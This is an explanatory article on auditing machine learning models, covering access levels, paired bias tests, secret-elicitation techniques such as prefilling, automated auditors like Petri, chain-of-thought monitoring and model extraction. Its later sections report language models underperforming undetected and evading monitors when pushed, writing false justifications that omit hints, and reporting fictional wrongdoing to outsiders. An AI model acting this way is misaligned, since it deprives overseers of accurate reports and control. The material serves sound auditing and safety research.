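# Auditing machine learning models: testing them as black boxes or reverse-engineering them

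## What is a black-box audit, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer a model?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Its developers supply examples, such as past loan applications and their outcomes, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples. Lenders use such models to score borrowers, and employers use them to sort job applications. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from very large amounts of text.

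An audit examines a model in a structured way against a stated claim or standard. The model's provider, the organisation that builds or runs it, controls how much the auditor can see. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends the model inputs, called queries, and judges it by its outputs. An auditor who reverse-engineers the model tries to work out how it produces those outputs.

Auditing a model involves both testing it and judging whether the results support a claim about it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain noise of a stated severity. A tester adds the noise and measures the accuracy. The auditor must then judge whether the measurement is adequate evidence for the claim, and state the limits of that judgement, because a classifier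 that passes with noise may still fail in fog.

Authors disagree about whether the word "audit" implies a particular level of access. In *Opening AI's Black Box* (Penn Engineering, 2026), an interview, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes AI audits as probing a system without direct access to its internals. Metaxa relates them to studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to check whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. One of the earliest known cases concerned SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and collected data on the problem, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information"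 in its definition of an audit of the most capable AI systems. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Metaxa suggests that auditors currently have to work from the outside because companies are secretive, and hopes that regulators will require more cooperation.

### A lender's model

A small invented example makes the later distinctions easier to follow. A lender scores each application with this formula:

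log-odds of approval = −4 + 0.1 × (income in thousands) + 0.3 × (years employed)

The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Suppose the lender approves every application with log-odds above zero. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and five years in work gets −4 + 4 + 1.5 = 1.5, or a probability of about 82%, and receives the loan. With an income of 25,000 and two years in work, the result is −0.9, or about 29%, and the lender refuses. An extra year of employment raises the log-odds by as much as an extra 3,000 of income.

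The model also has a hidden rule to refuse every application that arrives at night from one postcode, whatever the applicant earns. Such applications make up 1 in 10,000 of those the lender receives.

### Weights, activations and gradients

The numbers 0.1 and 0.3 in the formula are weights, multipliers that set how strongly each input counts and stay the same for every application. (The −4 is technically a "bias", but people usually count biases among a model's weights.) An activation is a number that a neural network computes internally while processing a particular input, so it changes from one application to the next. A gradient measures how much an output would change for a small change in an input or an internal value. Here the gradient of the log-odds with respect to income is 0.1 per thousand.

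A neural network chains together many small calculations of this sort. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies the activations of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple further step, often replacing any negative number with zero. Without this further step, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, which cannot represent a rule that applies only when two conditions occur together.

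With the step, a single unit is enough for the lender's hidden rule. Let *night* be 1 for an application that arrives at night and 0 otherwise, and let *postcode* be 1 for the one postcode and 0 for all others. The unit computes

h = max(0, *night* + *postcode* − 1)

which comes to 1 when both conditions hold and to 0 in every other case. If the network then adds −100 × h to the log-odds, no ordinary income can rescue the application. For a daytime applicant from elsewhere, h is 0. The gradient with respect to *postcode* is 0 as well, because a small change still leaves the sum inside the brackets below zero. An auditor who looked only at that applicant's gradients would conclude that postcodes make no difference.

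Software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights of a large network during training. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure, usually for less time, to a model that has already been trained.

### The four kinds of access

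*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four kinds and matches each to the techniques it permits. Many of these techniques are "attacks", meaning inputs designed to make a system fail.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | Run test sets; write attacks by hand; borrow attacks that worked on another model; search for failures by trial and error |
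| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | All of the above; use the probabilities to guide the search |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | All of the above; compute attacks from gradients; alter activations directly; study the internal mechanism; fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the provider's own test results | Review the data, the code and the development method; aim new tests at what the provider's tests left out |

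Gradients make the largest difference to the search for failures. For an image classifier, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely, so the auditor doesn't have to guess. Gradients are harder to use with text because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, but researchers have found ways to do it. Auditors who lack access to a model's gradients can sometimes use another model's instead. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading language models at the time, came from running a white-box method on an openly available model and then trying the result on the closed ones.

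Black-, grey- and white-box access give an auditor progressively more access to the model. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels, and an auditor who has all of a provider's manuals and training data but nothing else cannot query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run white-box procedures through an interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers. These auditors can do everything in the white-box row, but they cannot copy the model.

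A black-box auditor of the lender's model sees "approved" or "refused". An auditor with grey-box access might also see the 82%. White-box access lets the auditor see the weight of −100, and outside-the-box access might let the auditor find the memo in which someone asked for that weight.

These labels are not standard. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, the prompts in force and the records of an AI agent's actions, but none of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would class most of that material as outside-the-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, each combining a degree of access to the model with a degree of information about it. So a "grey-box audit" may have used output probabilities without logs, or logs without probabilities.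 An audit report is more useful if it lists what the auditor had instead of giving only the label.

### Two meanings of "black box"

The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering and spread through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of the field, described the problem in the 1950s: an engineer is given a sealed box with terminals and must deduce what is inside by applying voltages to the inputs and reading the outputs. Engineers sometimes faced this problem in practice. When a sealed bombsight went wrong, for example, someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby concluded that the experimenter can never learn more than the record of inputs and outputs contains, and that this record cannot identify the circuit in the box, because different circuits can produce identical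 records. Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, gave the approach a general mathematical form to show both what it can do and its limits. He called his own theory "superficial" because it leaves out the structure of the box. Software testers adopted the same idea, checking a program's outputs against its specification without reading the code, even when the code is available. The Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics, gives an everyday example of choosing to ignore the inside: one can estimate a city's total carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel that enters it, without considering individual chimneys.

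In discussions of AI, "black box" has two meanings that people often confuse. A model can be a black box because the auditor may not look inside. The lender's formula is an example. It fits on one line, and anyone who saw it would understand it, but the lender keeps it secret. A model can also be a black box because nobody understands what is inside, even people who have all the weights. Some companies publish their models at least in part, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. Anyone with suitable hardware can print out the weights of such a model, but they will see only billions of unlabeled numbers.

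A commercial chatbot is usually a black box in both senses, because its internals are secret and poorly understood. A contract or a law can remove the secrecy by giving an auditor white-box access, but only research can make the internals understandable. In 2024, Casper and colleagues cited thorough accounts of how networks perform simple tasks, but described extending this work to large models as an open challenge.

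### Two meanings of "reverse engineering"

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) lists reverse engineering as an auditing method, alongside reviewing code and collecting data that users donate. The term "reverse engineering" covers two quite different activities.

In external reconstruction, the auditor queries a model and uses only its answers to build a copy, or a simpler stand-in, that gives the same answers. An auditor who can see the probabilities from the lender's model might submit pairs of applications that differ only in income, find that each extra thousand adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and continue this way until they have the whole formula. This is reverse engineering, and it needs only black- or grey-box access. The resulting formula is a second model, which would agree with the lender's on at least 9,999 in every 10,000 applications but would still lack the postcode rule.

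In mechanistic interpretability, the auditor looks for the internal computations that cause particular outputs, which requires white-box access or its equivalent in practice. In the lender's network, the auditor would find the unit h, see that its activation is 1 on the unexplained refusals and 0 elsewhere, then force it to 0 and watch the refusals of well-paid applicants turn into approvals. The result is an account of how the model itself works, though it can be wrong or incomplete. Real networks seldom store a rule as neatly as this one does.

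### What an audit can claim

Audits differ in what they set out to establish, and the same evidence can be conclusive for one claim and nearly worthless for another.

If an auditor claims only that a failure exists, one query can prove it, whatever the model's other answers are. Suppose the auditor submits an application at night from the postcode in question, with an income of 60,000 and ten years of employment. The formula gives log-odds of 5, a probability above 99%, but the model rejects the application. The same application succeeds at noon.

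To claim how often failures occur, an auditor needs a sample and must decide what to count. The hidden rule applies to 0.01% of all applications, but to 100% of the night-time applications from one postcode. Fewer than 0.01% of applicants lose a loan because of it, since some of those affected would have been rejected for their income anyway. Metaxa's group faced the same issue when it compared thousands of chatbot answers about abortion with the law in each US state. According to Penn Engineering, the answers were accurate about 78% of the time on average across the 50 states, but 99% of the time in Vermont and only 44% in North Dakota, where the average would give readers far too low an estimate of the risk.

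Showing that a failure never occurs is much harder. Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. Knowledge of the internals can sometimes provide a guarantee. Anyone who reads the lender's full formula can see that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, because income enters the formula only once, with a positive weight. This holds even for applications that nobody has submitted. For large models, the evidence is weaker. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor may read many conversations and find no pandering. Also showing that the model's internal activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way, although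 this depends on the auditor's tools being good enough to find such information.

Finally, an auditor may claim that the model decides for a certain reason. A second lender's network might estimate the ethnic make-up of every postcode and refuse night-time applications wherever the estimate passes some threshold, which it does in only one postcode. The two lenders' models would give identical answers to every possible query, so an auditor could not tell from the answers which one discriminates by ethnicity and which has a rule about a postcode. A regulator would care a great deal about the difference, and so would a refused applicant in the European Union, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that when language models explain their own decisions, the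 explanations tend not to match the process that produced the decisions.

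## How can a model be tested through its inputs and outputs alone?

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can learn different things by choosing different inputs. Running a random sample of applications through a lender's model shows how often it refuses people. To test whether a single detail affects the decision, the auditor can submit two applications that differ only in that detail. Language models allow further techniques, because an auditor can give them almost any text to continue and many of them write out their reasoning before they answer.

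### Sampled test sets

In the simplest black-box audit, the auditor gives the model a sample of inputs and counts the results. If the auditor knows the right answers, counting the correct outputs gives the model's accuracy. With language models, the auditor also needs questions that did not appear in the training data, since a model may repeat an answer it has seen. Casper and colleagues point out that access to the training data helps auditors avoid this problem.

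When a model makes decisions about people, auditors often compare approval rates across groups. A model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of applicants in every group. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, measure the departure from parity between two groups, i and j, as

μ(i, j) = E[f(X) | X in group i] − E[f(X) | X in group j]

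Here f(X) is 1 if the model approves applicant X and 0 if it refuses, and E is the average over the people who apply. The sign of the difference shows which group the model approves more often. With more than two groups, the overall measure is the largest difference between any two, so approval rates of 60%, 50% and 45% give a gap of 15 points.

Suppose an auditor sends the lender's model 200 applications from each of two groups, and it approves 120 from the first and 100 from the second. The approval rates are 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. Another sample would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error estimates how much such results vary:

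√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.0495, or 4.95 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.3 to 19.7 points. The sample is therefore good evidence that the first group does better, but it hardly shows by how much. To reduce the margin to 2 points either way, the auditor would need about 4,700 applicants per group.

An auditor can save effort by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Ajarra and Basu's method starts with a pool of applications and submits the ones whose answers will reveal the most about the difference between groups. It estimates that difference and identifies the parts of the population where it is largest.

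A parity gap measures a difference in outcomes but does not identify its cause. The lender's formula does not use group membership, but if applicants in the second group earn 5,000 less on average, their log-odds are 0.5 lower on average and fewer of them will get loans. Rules that affect few applicants barely change the gap. Even if everyone the hidden postcode rule affects belonged to one of two equally large groups, that group's approval rate would fall by at most 0.02 points.

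### Paired tests

An auditor can test whether an attribute changes the decision by submitting the same application twice and altering only that attribute. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

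Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models from eight providers. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They set the models to always choose the most probable answer, so that chance wouldn't affect the decisions.

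Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contain information about the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. The candidate with the White-sounding name got the interview in 953 and the other candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could easily arise by chance:

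χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If names made no difference on balance, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because the two candidates' qualifications cancel out. The 95% interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, a margin of about 0.3. With two unrelated samples of the same size, the margin could have been as large as 0.9.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training shifted the models' behaviour, but they did not test that explanation, and the reversal they describe depends on a single model from 2023. They used one prompt throughout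 and turned off the models' hidden reasoning where they could, so a commercial hiring product built on the same models might behave differently.

The average gap can also understate how often names change a model's answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 5.8% of pairs, but the gap was only 2.12 points because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Names could change a model's answers about thousands of candidates and still leave an average gap of zero.

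A paired test can miss an effect that depends on something the auditor kept fixed. For example, changing the postcode on daytime applications to the lender has no effect, because the hidden rule applies only at night. A factorial design deals with this by trying every combination of the chosen attributes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes one in which a language model received a start-up pitch whose founder varied by gender, origin, name, education and the country of their university. The researchers submitted each of the 216 combinations 25 times, which took 5,400 queries for each run of a model. Every further attribute would multiply that number.

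### What a name stands for

Résumés don't normally state a candidate's race, so auditors use names to suggest it, but names can also suggest social status. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that four language models all identified the intended race from every name in its audit. One model also judged 93% of the Black-sounding names to be lower-status, while another judged none of them that way, and no model judged any White-sounding name to be lower-status. A model that penalised perceived low status could therefore produce the same gap in results between Black- and White-sounding names as one that penalised race. *AgentFairBench* notes that an auditor would have to vary race while holding perceived status fixed to separate the two.

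Other ways of indicating race can lead to different conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. They measured how much each indication changed the answer compared with the same request without it, then checked whether different indications had similar effects.

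Black and White users whose race was indicated in the same way got very similar shifts, with a correlation of about 0.98. For users of the same race, the correlation between different kinds of indication was only about 0.66. Some of the similarity within each kind may come from the shared format, since a line giving the user's name could affect the answer whatever the name is. Even so, the choice of indication affected the conclusions about bias. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often produced one. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some indications favoured Black users and others disadvantaged them.

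Repeating a test with new names would not have revealed the problem. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with few names in common, and the results correlated at about 0.99. This agreement confirms only a finding about names, but an auditor could easily take it as confirming one about race.

The form of the question also affects the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between names showed a significant difference after correction, and asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did. A paired test is strong evidence that a particular change to the input altered the decision in a particular set-up, but to claim that the model discriminates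 by race, an auditor needs consistent results across several indications of race and more than one form of question.

### Automated search

Rare failures may never turn up in a sample, so auditors also search for them. A simple search program, which needs no gradients, starts with a few inputs, scores each output by how close it comes to a failure, makes small changes to the highest-scoring inputs and tries again. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot ever insults its users can rate its replies for rudeness, keep the messages that got the rudest replies and have another language model write variations on those messages.

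This works when some inputs come closer to failure than others. Under the lender's hidden rule, the probability of approval stays exactly the same until both conditions hold, so seeing that probability through grey-box access would not help the search.

A lucky guess about where to look can help much more. If the lender serves 1,000 postcodes and the auditor happens to submit one well-paid applicant from each at midnight, the auditor will find the rule within 1,000 queries. An auditor who samples ordinary applications at random will need 10,000 on average to find one that the rule covers, and may not notice the rule even then if the applicant's income is low. According to Casper and colleagues, black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

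An automated search can prove that failures exist, but the number it finds is a poor measure of how common they are in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find them.

### Drawing out what a language model knows

A language model continues text. In a chatbot, software marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, and developers train the model to write the reply in a certain way. An auditor who only chats with the model sees the behaviour this training produced. Other techniques give the model different text to continue and may produce different behaviour.

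Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried several of these methods on models they had trained to keep secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but had learned never to write the word itself. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the assistant's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A model that would normally refuse may complete the sentence, because its reply already begins with an admission.

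The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message. In one of Cywiński and colleagues' examples, the assistant declines to reveal its secret and invites the user to guess, and the model then writes the user's guess. The idea is that the model learned to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, and may not keep it when writing as someone else.

Raw text completion removes the chat format, so the model continues a plain passage with no user or assistant in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this method and the other two in a test of auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours. The best results in its comparison came from having a second language model write many different prompts for each technique and collect all the answers.

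Answers obtained in these ways need checking, because a model with no secret will probably still write something after "My secret is:". An auditor can try the same opening on a similar model that lacks the suspected behaviour, and check whether the audited model gives its answer repeatedly and whether that answer fits its other behaviour.

Cywiński and colleagues class all of these techniques as black-box, because the auditor only supplies text and reads what the model adds to it. But the techniques require more control over the text than a chat window gives. According to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a tool discussed below, prefilling is off by default because many of the most capable models no longer allow it.

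### Automated auditors

One person can hold only so many conversations with a model, so developers have built software agents to do it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source system in which one language model, the auditor, questions another, the target, and a third, the judge, scores the conversation. (Anthropic is the company that develops Claude.)

A human researcher first writes a short description of a scenario, known as a seed. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditor model poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and asks the target to recommend investments. The target has access to files showing that the firm will update it the next day to push risky investments on every client, because these bring in higher fees. The researcher wants to know whether the target will try to resist the change.

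The auditor model writes the target's instructions, sends messages, invents tools such as an email account and makes up the results when the target uses them. If the target refuses or the conversation is unproductive, the auditor model can return to an earlier point and try something else. The judge then picks out relevant quotations, writes a summary and scores the conversation for traits such as deception or flattery. Anthropic found that collecting quotations first made the judge less likely to invent details. The current version of Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, allows up to 30 turns per conversation by default and scores 38 traits from 1 to 10.

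In its first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models each acted as auditor on every seed, which produced 555 conversations with each target. The same five models then judged every conversation, which gave 2,775 sets of scores per target. Using several judges was a sensible precaution, because Anthropic found slight evidence that some of them favoured models from their own developer.

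The scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often a model misbehaves. Most seeds don't try to provoke any given behaviour, so the average depends heavily on which seeds the researcher includes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures the frequency and severity of one behaviour across many generated scenarios. That frequency may still differ from the frequency in ordinary use.

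Individual conversations can be informative even when the averages are hard to interpret. In the first trial, some models that discovered apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were responding partly to the narrative pattern. The auditor model can also distort such a test. In some of the whistleblowing scenarios, it asked leading questions about whether any authorities should know, so the test ended up measuring how readily the target followed suggestions.

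Artificial scenarios also make models recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), which may change how they behave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. When Anthropic later handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, it also announced an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs explains that Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with its real instructions and tools, so the auditor model has less to invent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked on Dish and has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

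Models used as judges may also decline to rate some conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two models to rate the auditor's side of 893 conversations. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly because of content about weapons or hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 9. An audit that relied on Claude Opus 5 alone would have lost 14% of its conversations, many of them on subjects where mistakes could do the most harm.

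### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. This text is also an output. The model produces it word by word, as it does the answer, and reading it does not directly reveal the model's activations. A provider can withhold the chain of thought, so two auditors with black-box access may see different amounts of the model's output.

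The written reasoning contributes to the answer, because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes the later ones. But much of the computation takes place in the activations, and the model may not write down everything that influenced it. Researchers can test this with paired testing, by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a press summary of recent research, describes such an experiment, which Anthropic published in 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Anthropic's researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint.

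Some researchers dispute that leaving out a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were classed as faithful by other measures. The low percentages therefore show that the reasoning is often incomplete, not necessarily that it is false. Still, an auditor who wants to know why a model refused a loan may need the part that was left out.

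A model's written reasoning can be useful to an auditor even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it intends to cheat and then cheats, the auditor learns something that might not have been apparent from the final answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring this reasoning, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers could lose the ability to do it through their own design choices.

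Reports from OpenAI became less encouraging during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that models' poor control over their written reasoning was reassuring, because a model that cannot easily change what it writes as it reasons will have trouble hiding a plan from its monitors.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating. The trade publication Forkast reported that one measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes escaped notice on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model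 to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor overall. It found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning in innocent-looking text. It still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Astra's looped architecture added to the concern. It passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes the next word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

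OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain changes to their architecture, could solve more problems without writing down any steps. Training by reward and on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI expects both trends to make models harder to monitor as they become more capable, but calls its two measures imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

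Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of cases where GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation includes neither the number of records nor an explanation for the result, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Other researchers have found situations in which seeing the reasoning helped. AISI pointed out that models from one family may share blind spots. A plausible account of an action may also make it look acceptable. An auditor can guard against this by judging the actions before reading the reasoning.

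Further training may reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. It improved monitoring in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. But a model can earn the reward without stating its real reasons. If a lender's model refused applicants because of their postcode and wrote "income too low" each time, its reasoning would predict the refusals but give the wrong cause.

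## How much of a model can be reconstructed from its answers?

Since a model's own explanations can be false, an auditor may prefer to reconstruct its rule from its answers. How well this works depends on what the auditor already knows. Three answers are enough to recover the lender's formula if the auditor has guessed its form, but no number of answers can identify a machine the auditor knows nothing about.

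### Machines that experiments cannot identify

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another by a fixed rule, and the experimenter sees only the outputs. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) restates Moore's result that, for any finite experiment on an unknown machine, other machines would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another.

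As Fields points out, observations can set a lower limit on the number of states a device has, but never an upper limit. Suppose a device has a button and a lamp, and the lamp has stayed dark for 1,000 presses. The device may have a single state and never light the lamp, or it may have 1,001 states, count the presses and light the lamp on the next one. One more press would distinguish between these two, but if the lamp stayed dark, a device that counts one press further would still be possible. Similarly, an auditor can show from answers alone that a lender's model depends on income, but not that it depends on nothing else.

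With more help, a learner can do better. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, gave a method for exactly identifying a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a string of symbols and then accepts or rejects it. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string (a membership query), much as an auditor asks whether a lender approves a particular applicant. It can also propose a complete machine and ask whether it is right (an equivalence query). If the proposal is wrong, the reply includes a counterexample, which is a string that the two machines treat differently.

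Angluin's method groups strings by which endings the machine accepts after them. If the machine accepts string A followed by a 1 but rejects string B followed by a 1, then A and B left it in different states. Once the groups are stable, the learner proposes a machine with one state per group. Each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had wrongly merged with another, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals.

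An auditor can send membership queries but has no one to answer equivalence queries. This matters most when a model reacts to one rare input. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a machine that accepts only one secret string of n zeros and ones, like a password. Each wrong guess rules out only one string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses, or 1,048,575 for a password of 20 binary digits. Even knowing a limit on the machine's size doesn't make learning from membership queries alone efficient, according to *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990). With an equivalence query, the learner could propose a machine that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample would be the password.

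The lender's hidden rule works like a short password with two parts, the hour and the postcode. If an auditor could submit the formula without the rule and ask whether it matched the lender's model everywhere, the reply would have to include a night-time application from that postcode as a counterexample.

Angluin's substitute for the equivalence query is to compare the two models' answers on randomly drawn inputs. If they agree on enough inputs, the learner accepts the proposed model. This test doesn't establish that the models are equivalent, but it shows that the proposed model is probably wrong on no more than a chosen fraction of inputs. An auditor who tolerated errors on 1 application in 1,000 would be right to accept the lender's formula without the postcode rule, because omitting the rule changes the answer on fewer than 1 in 10,000.

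### Solving for the lender's weights

Suppose the auditor guesses that the lender uses a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The unknowns are the constant b, the weight w₁ on income in thousands and the weight w₂ on years employed. The auditor submits three applicants with (income, years) of (40, 0), (50, 0) and (40, 5), and the model returns probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.82. Their log-odds are approximately 0, 1 and 1.5, which gives three equations:

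b + 40w₁ = 0

b + 50w₁ = 1

b + 40w₁ + 5w₂ = 1.5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.1, so b = −4. Subtracting the first from the third gives w₂ = 0.3. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the general case, in which a logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns and d + 1 random queries will almost always determine them. The probabilities must be precise, however. The two-decimal figures above give weights of 0.0995 and 0.303 instead of 0.1 and 0.3.

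An auditor who suspected the hour and the postcode could add them as inputs and send two more queries. Both would describe the first applicant, applying at night from an ordinary postcode in one and by day from the suspicious postcode in the other. The model would return 0.50 for both, so both new weights would be zero. With five equations and five unknowns, the auditor would find an exact solution and wrongly conclude that neither input matters. A sixth query combining the two conditions would expose the mistake, since a weighted sum can't represent the hidden rule.

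If the lender returns only yes or no, the auditor can't recover the scale of the weights. Doubling every number in the formula would raise one applicant's probability from 82% to 95%, but every decision would stay the same. The auditor can still find the ratios between the weights. Applicants with no years in work are approved once their income reaches 40,000, and those with five years once it reaches 25,000, so each year of work is worth 3,000 of income. Repeated halving takes about ten queries to narrow each threshold from a range of 100,000 to one of 100. Finding both thresholds therefore takes about 20 queries, and still reveals less than the auditor could learn from three queries that returned probabilities.

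Some providers also explain their decisions. One kind of explanation, a counterfactual, gives the closest input that would have received a different decision. If we measure straight-line distance in thousands and years, the counterfactual for the applicant with (40, 5) is (38.5, 0.5), on the boundary between approval and refusal. The changes of 1.5 and 4.5 have the same 1 to 3 ratio as the weights. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that for any model with a straight boundary, one counterfactual is enough to show whether a particular feature affects the decision. The proof assumes that the provider answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the type of model.

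### Copying models behind commercial services

Tramèr and colleagues tried reconstruction on services from Amazon and BigML, which trained models for customers and ran queries on them. They trained the target models on public data in their own accounts, so that no customer was harmed. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries. Copying a decision tree that BigML had trained on German credit data took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. The copies gave the same answers as the originals on every test input.

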